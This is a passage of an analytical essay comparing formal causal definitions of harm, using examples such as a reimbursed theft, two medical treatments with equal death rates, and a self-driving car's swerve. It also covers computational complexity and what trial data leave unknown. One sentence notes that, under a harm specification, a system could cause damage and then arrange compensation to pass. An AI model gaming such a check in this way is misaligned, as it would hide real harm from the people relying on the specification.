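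Here Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict that Batman caused harm. They argue that leaving Robin without clubs is different from causing a robbery, and that saying Batman caused harm is not the same as blaming him. The distinction between harm and blame has independent support. One of Ben Bradley's requirements for a theory of harm is that it should not presuppose that harming is wrong, and Rabenberg, in *Harm*, finds this requirement unobjectionable. The verdict also does not depend on Halpern's permissive test, since keeping the clubs is an ordinary but-for cause of the robbery.

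The drawback of neutrality is clear in the quantitative form. Let r be Robin's utility after the robbery and d his default, which is his utility with neither clubs nor a robbery. Eve, the robber, causes harm of d − r. Batman could have left Robin even better off than the default, but the formula caps the comparison at d, so his harm is also d − r, even though he only kept his own property. Without a separate account of responsibility or permission, an AI system told to minimise this quantity would have to give things away whenever doing so might prevent a crime.

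### A theft that leaves no loss

The definition can also understate harm. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Bob has $1, or a utility of 1, and Alice steals $K from him by hacking his credit card. A colleague gives him $K out of pity. If Bob's default is the dollar he started with, he ends up at the default, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. The definition gives a harm of K only if the default is at least 1 + K, which is more than Bob ever had and depends on how much Alice chose to steal. The rival definition gives a harm of K if one ignores the theft's effect on the colleague.

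Richens and his coauthors say that stealing is harmful even if someone reimburses the victim. Beckers and colleagues answer that this makes sense only if harm is a moral notion close to blame. On their view, Alice may have done wrong, but Bob has lost nothing. This reply is consistent with what they say about the robbery, and it is most convincing if Bob never notices the theft. If he spends a week without money, the modeller can include that week in the outcome, which may well lower its utility below the default. Anyone using the definition as a safety specification would have to choose carefully what the outcome includes, because otherwise a system that did damage and then arranged compensation could pass.

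### Two treatments with the same death rate

Most of these disagreements come up in one medical example. Half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 20% of patients die, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Both groups of researchers say this is because treatment 1 does less harm.

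In Richens and colleagues' model, three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic and cures everyone else. Survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, so expected harm is the proportion of patients harmed.

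| | Deaths | Counterfactual harm (default: no treatment) | BCH harm (default: cure) | But-for causes only, all alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 16% |

The 46% for no treatment under the BCH definition and all of the last column are new calculations from the published model.

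Counterfactual harm is zero for treatment 1 because every patient who dies on it would also have died untreated. By the same measure, treatment 2 harms the half of allergic patients who would have recovered untreated, or 10% of all patients. *Quantifying Harm* compares each option with both of the others. It assigns treatment 1 a harm of 16% because treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of the 20% who die on treatment 1. It assigns treatment 2 the full 20% because the allergic reaction kills patients before the disease can, which counts as causing their deaths even if the disease would have killed them too.

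The difference between 16% and 20% therefore comes from preemption. In this model, 4% of patients are not robust, are resistant to treatment 1 and are allergic to treatment 2, so they die whatever the doctor does. The BCH definition counts them as harmed by treatment 2 but not by treatment 1. If one counts only but-for causes, the two treatments tie at 16%. So the BCH explanation of why doctors prefer treatment 1 depends entirely on these patients. A doctor might still care about the difference between killing them and failing to save them, but Richens and colleagues' explanation, that treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered if left alone, is more natural.

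*Quantifying Harm* objects that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and would therefore prefer no treatment to treatment 2. This follows only if λ is large enough, because the rival method maximises U − λh instead of simply minimising harm. No treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3. But Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in their study of drug doses, and described a relatively large λ as appropriate for medicine. At those values, if treatment 2 were the only one available, their system would leave patients untreated and let 50% die instead of 20%. A different default could avoid this, but they would need to justify the change. The BCH definition handles this better, since it counts treating nobody as harming 46% of patients.

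Richens and colleagues object to the 16% figure because treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. Medical researchers usually measure a drug's harms against a control group, so they would say that treatment 1 is less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, not that it harms them. The BCH figure also depends on which other treatments are available. If treatment 2 did not exist, the harm of treatment 1 would fall from 16% to zero, although the drug would have the same effect on every patient who took it.

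## Whether harm can be computed, and from which causal model

The BCH definition compares what happened with every alternative, so the harm done by treatment 1 depends on which other treatments exist. Each comparison also requires trying every set of facts that Halpern's test allows to be held fixed. If a model has 10 two-valued variables besides the action and the outcome, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. With 40 variables there are about 1.1 trillion. The difficulty is the number of sets, since checking each one takes a single pass through the equations. A system that minimises expected harm must also repeat the search for each action it might take and each context it might be in.

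### The cost of the search

The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* proves that deciding whether an event harmed someone is "DP-complete", which means it is as hard as any problem that combines two kinds of difficulty. The first is finding an alternative and a set of fixed facts that together give a better outcome. This may take a long search, although anyone can check a proposed combination quickly. The second is checking AC3, the rule that a cause contains no superfluous part. A single counterexample shows that an event breaks this rule, but confirming that it satisfies the rule may mean checking every smaller part of the event. In the worst case, the time needed is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

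The problem comes from the causal test. Any question about whether A caused B becomes a question about harm if B has a utility of 0, its absence has a utility of 1, and the default is 1.

Computing the amount of harm is complete for the complexity class FP^NP[log n]. An algorithm can find the amount by checking whether it is at least some middle value, discarding half of the possible values, and repeating. With 1,000 possible values, about ten checks are enough, but each check requires a hard search.

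Richens and colleagues object in *Counterfactual harm* that this rules the definition out for most of machine learning. Their example is the aripiprazole model, which rests on a meta-analysis of randomised trials. It predicts the improvement y in a patient's symptoms at a daily dose a as

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random, and ε is noise. Doses and outcomes are continuous, so nobody can list them all. The rival measure compares each dose only with a dose of zero, and an exact formula gives its expected value. The best dose falls from 19.3 mg a day with no aversion to harm to 17.3 mg when λ is 100.

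For this model, the objection is weaker than it looks. The BCH papers assume that every variable has finitely many values, but rounding doses between 0 and 30 mg to the nearest tenth leaves only 301 options. The model has no variables between the dose and the outcome, so there are no facts to hold fixed, and each simulated patient needs only 300 comparisons. The objection is much stronger for sequences of decisions. A doctor who chooses among five treatments at each of twelve monthly visits has about 244 million possible courses of treatment, and the BCH definition compares the actual course with all the others. Using a default action instead requires only one comparison.

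Beckers and his coauthors accept the worst-case results but doubt that they will matter much in practice, because they expect many models to need only a few variables. This is plausible for the investigation of a single accident. For example, the two-option model of Bob's car has three variables that one could hold fixed, so there are eight sets to try. A small model is less plausible for the plan to verify an AI system against a world model, because the world model would have to be detailed enough to predict the system's effects.

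When a causal model has many variables, Beckers and colleagues suggest that a policymaker could evaluate harm in a simpler, more abstract model. But simplifying a model can change what counts as harm. If the simpler model no longer distinguishes death by heart attack from death by cannonball, it is impossible to hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, and the heart attack no longer counts as harming him. Whoever simplifies a model therefore has to know which details matter before testing for harm.

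*Quantifying Harm* also suggests, without proof, that symmetry should make the computation easier for large-scale policies. If 40 variables had the same value and played the same role, only the number held fixed would matter, leaving 41 cases to check instead of 1.1 trillion. Symmetry would help little where people differ in ways that affect their outcomes.

The paper's remaining reply is that but-for causes often suffice. The but-for test holds nothing fixed, so the computation grows only with the number of alternatives, which is manageable for a single decision with few options. However, the test cannot handle preemption, which is why Halpern's test was adopted, and it makes the two treatments equally harmful at 16%. A system could use the but-for test only in cases without preemption, but it would need a way to recognise them.

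### Which options the model includes

In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm and accidentally breaks it. Shiffrin thinks the rescue harmed Betty, because Veronica could have saved her without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues show that the verdict depends on whether the model includes that option. If Veronica can only break Betty's arm or leave her in the river, the rescue does no harm under any default, because the alternative is worse. If Veronica can also rescue her unhurt, breaking her arm is a harm when the default is being saved with an unbroken arm, but not when the default is drowning. They consider drowning quite a defensible default, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty.

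Bob's complaint about his car has the same form. He says that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered into the oncoming lane and back. If he is right, adding the alert to the model as a third option makes the swerve a strict harm, because alerting him would have left him unhurt. The harm of the swerve stays at 0.5, but the harm of doing nothing rises from 0.5 to 1.

Beckers and his coauthors do not expect there to be a single correct causal model. They argue that people cannot properly debate whether harm occurred until they state the causal structure they have in mind, and that a formal model shows exactly where they disagree. They add that applying the definition requires guidelines for choosing variables, values and defaults, but they leave others to develop those guidelines.

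This is very useful to a court because it turns a dispute about the word "harm" into a question about whether Bob could have avoided the crash in eight seconds, and experts can give evidence on that. The court would still have to decide which options belong in the model. The manufacturer built only two into the car, but if the model included only the built-in options, manufacturers could avoid findings of strict harm by giving their cars fewer of them.

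An AI system has to act before anyone has settled the dispute. One approach is to make Bob's skill a background variable and give it a probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he could avoid the crash if alerted, and that otherwise he hits the stationary car. Applying the BCH formula to this extended model gives:

| Action | Expected utility | Expected harm | Expected strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
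| Alert Bob | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Steer into the fence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A car that minimised expected harm would alert Bob, although nine times in ten this ends in the worse collision, and it would make the same choice for any probability above zero. Steering into the fence always counts as a harm of 0.5, because even when Bob could not have avoided the crash, the test holds fixed that he did not hit the stationary car. Counting only strict harm gives the sensible answer. *Quantifying Harm* mentions that one could measure strict harm this way but sets H3 aside because it rarely plays a role, though in this example H3 determines what the car should do.

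### What a trial leaves unknown

The calculations so far assume the equations are known. *Quantifying Harm* assigns probabilities to contexts but does not account for uncertainty about the equations, which in practice have to be learned from data.

Even a perfect randomised trial leaves part of the causal model unknown, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Suppose that half of the patients given a drug recover and the rest die, and that the same is true of patients not given it. The drug may have no effect, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results would be the same, but the drug harms nobody in the first case and half of the patients who take it in the second.

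Partly for this reason, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether harm should depend on how the same patient would have fared under another treatment. They describe an alternative, interventionist harm, in which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility for patients with the same relevant known features is lower than that of no treatment. A trial can estimate each expected utility from a separate group of patients. They also argue that this definition fits medical ethics better, because doctors who prescribe a treatment that trials have shown to be no worse than the standard one meet their duty of care, even though some of their patients would have done better on the standard one. They note that trial data are sometimes enough for the counterfactual approach too, for example if the outcome under one treatment is certain, or if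 harms and benefits have equal weight and the unknown quantities cancel.

The tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud shows how the missing information affects decisions. If the sixth of patients who would have died untreated are among the half who develop resistant disease on strong antibiotics, two-thirds of all patients benefit from the antibiotics, since resistant disease is still better than death. If they are among the half who are cured, only half of all patients benefit. Someone who gives a harm between one and two times the weight of a benefit cannot tell from the trial whether to recommend the antibiotics.

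Interventionist harm avoids this problem but depends heavily on the exact utilities. The three options tie only because Sawant and Stensrud assign the six possible outcomes utilities from 1 to 6. Other utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order can produce any ranking of the options.

Richens and colleagues argue against giving up counterfactuals. They consider objectives that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as standard machine learning objectives do. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, for any such objective some change in how actions lead to outcomes could lead a system pursuing it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrained. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm with at least as much expected utility. Because the theorem relies on their own measure of harm, it gives little reason for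 concern to anyone who prefers the interventionist definition.

### How far the objection reaches

The BCH definition also compares outcomes for the same person, so trial data do not determine how much harm it assigns. The 16% figure for treatment 1 assumes that the effects of the treatments are independent. With the same death rates, the figure could be anything from zero, if the same patients would die on either treatment, to 20%, if treatment 2 would save everyone who dies on treatment 1.

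Choosing the least harmful action can require less information. If one counts only but-for causes and uses the same default d throughout, the BCH formula for the harm that action a does to a person simplifies to

min(d, the best utility any option would give) − min(d, the utility under a).

The term before the minus sign is the same for every action, so the action with the least expected harm is the one with the highest expected utility when any utility above the default is counted as equal to the default. A trial can estimate this expected utility for each treatment separately.

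In the tuberculosis example, suppose the default is latent disease, with a utility of 4. The capped expected utilities are 3.5 for no treatment, about 3.2 for weak antibiotics and 3 for strong ones, so no treatment does the least harm and strong antibiotics do the most. This ranking does not depend on what the trials leave unknown. It also cannot be circular, as the ranking was when Sawant and Stensrud compared the treatments in pairs.

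This answers the objection for decisions based on but-for causes, but it makes minimising harm a form of maximising expected utility with a ceiling. It also explains why the two treatments with equal death rates tie. Distinguishing them by preemption requires evidence about how patients died, but not about which patients would have recovered untreated.

*Quantifying Harm* joins the debate over harm in precision medicine, but it discusses defaults and expected utility and does not explain how anyone could learn the probabilities of harm from data. In that debate, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would also consider how many patients a treatment helps and how many it makes worse off, with more weight on the latter. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern respond that Mueller and Pearl in effect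 make withholding treatment the default action, so their approach has the same problems as the definition in *Counterfactual harm*. Against Dawid, Senn, Sarvet and Stensrud, they repeat their objections to maximising expected utility, one of which is that it seems to require a hospital to kill a healthy passer-by if his organs would save five patients.

### Acting without the full model

Richens and colleagues do address the problem. In *Counterfactual harm* they suggest replacing the unknown harm with the highest value that the data allow. When the only outcomes are recovery and death,

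P(would recover untreated but die if treated) ≤ min(P(recover untreated), P(die if treated)).

A system that uses this limit in place of h in U − λh is sure to respect its chosen ratio of benefit to harm. But the limit is 20% for both treatments, whereas h is zero for one and 10% for the other, so the difference that the measure was meant to detect disappears. If λ is above 1.5, the system would also give neither treatment.

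Sarvet and Stensrud explain that one can narrow the range by combining a trial with records of ordinary care, in which patients and doctors choose the treatment themselves. Without better data, one needs further assumptions to narrow it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, examine what assumptions can add when causes work partly by chance, so that even complete knowledge of a patient would give only a probability of recovery. They prove that without further assumptions, the limits are the same as for deterministic models.

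Assuming that no hidden trait makes an outcome nearly certain does narrow the range of possible counterfactual harm. For example, suppose every patient's chance of survival lies between 10% and 90%, with or without treatment. The range for either of the two treatments then shrinks from 0–20% to 6–14%. But the assumption may be wrong. In the published model, hidden traits fully determine each patient's outcome, and the true counterfactual harm of treatment 1 is zero, outside the narrower range. Watson and Beckers give a test that can rule out some assumptions of this kind, but it would not rule out this one given these survival rates.

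The BCH definition uses deterministic equations, and a version that allowed for chance would need a different causal test. Beckers (2025) provides one in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* and reports that it gives almost the same results as his earlier definition of causation.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) explains when such models can support claims about what would have happened. Pearl's approach treats apparent chance as ignorance of hidden variables that fully determine the outcome. Beckers argues that such variables sometimes do not exist, but that counterfactuals still make sense if the model is causally complete, meaning that it leaves out no factor that directly influences the outcome. He acknowledges that completeness may be very hard to establish. Systems that people have built, including AI systems, are an important exception. Engineers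 may therefore be able to work out what a self-driving car would have done if its sensors had reported something else. But to decide whether the car harmed Bob, they would also need to know what would have happened to him, and nobody has a causally complete model of him from which to work that out.
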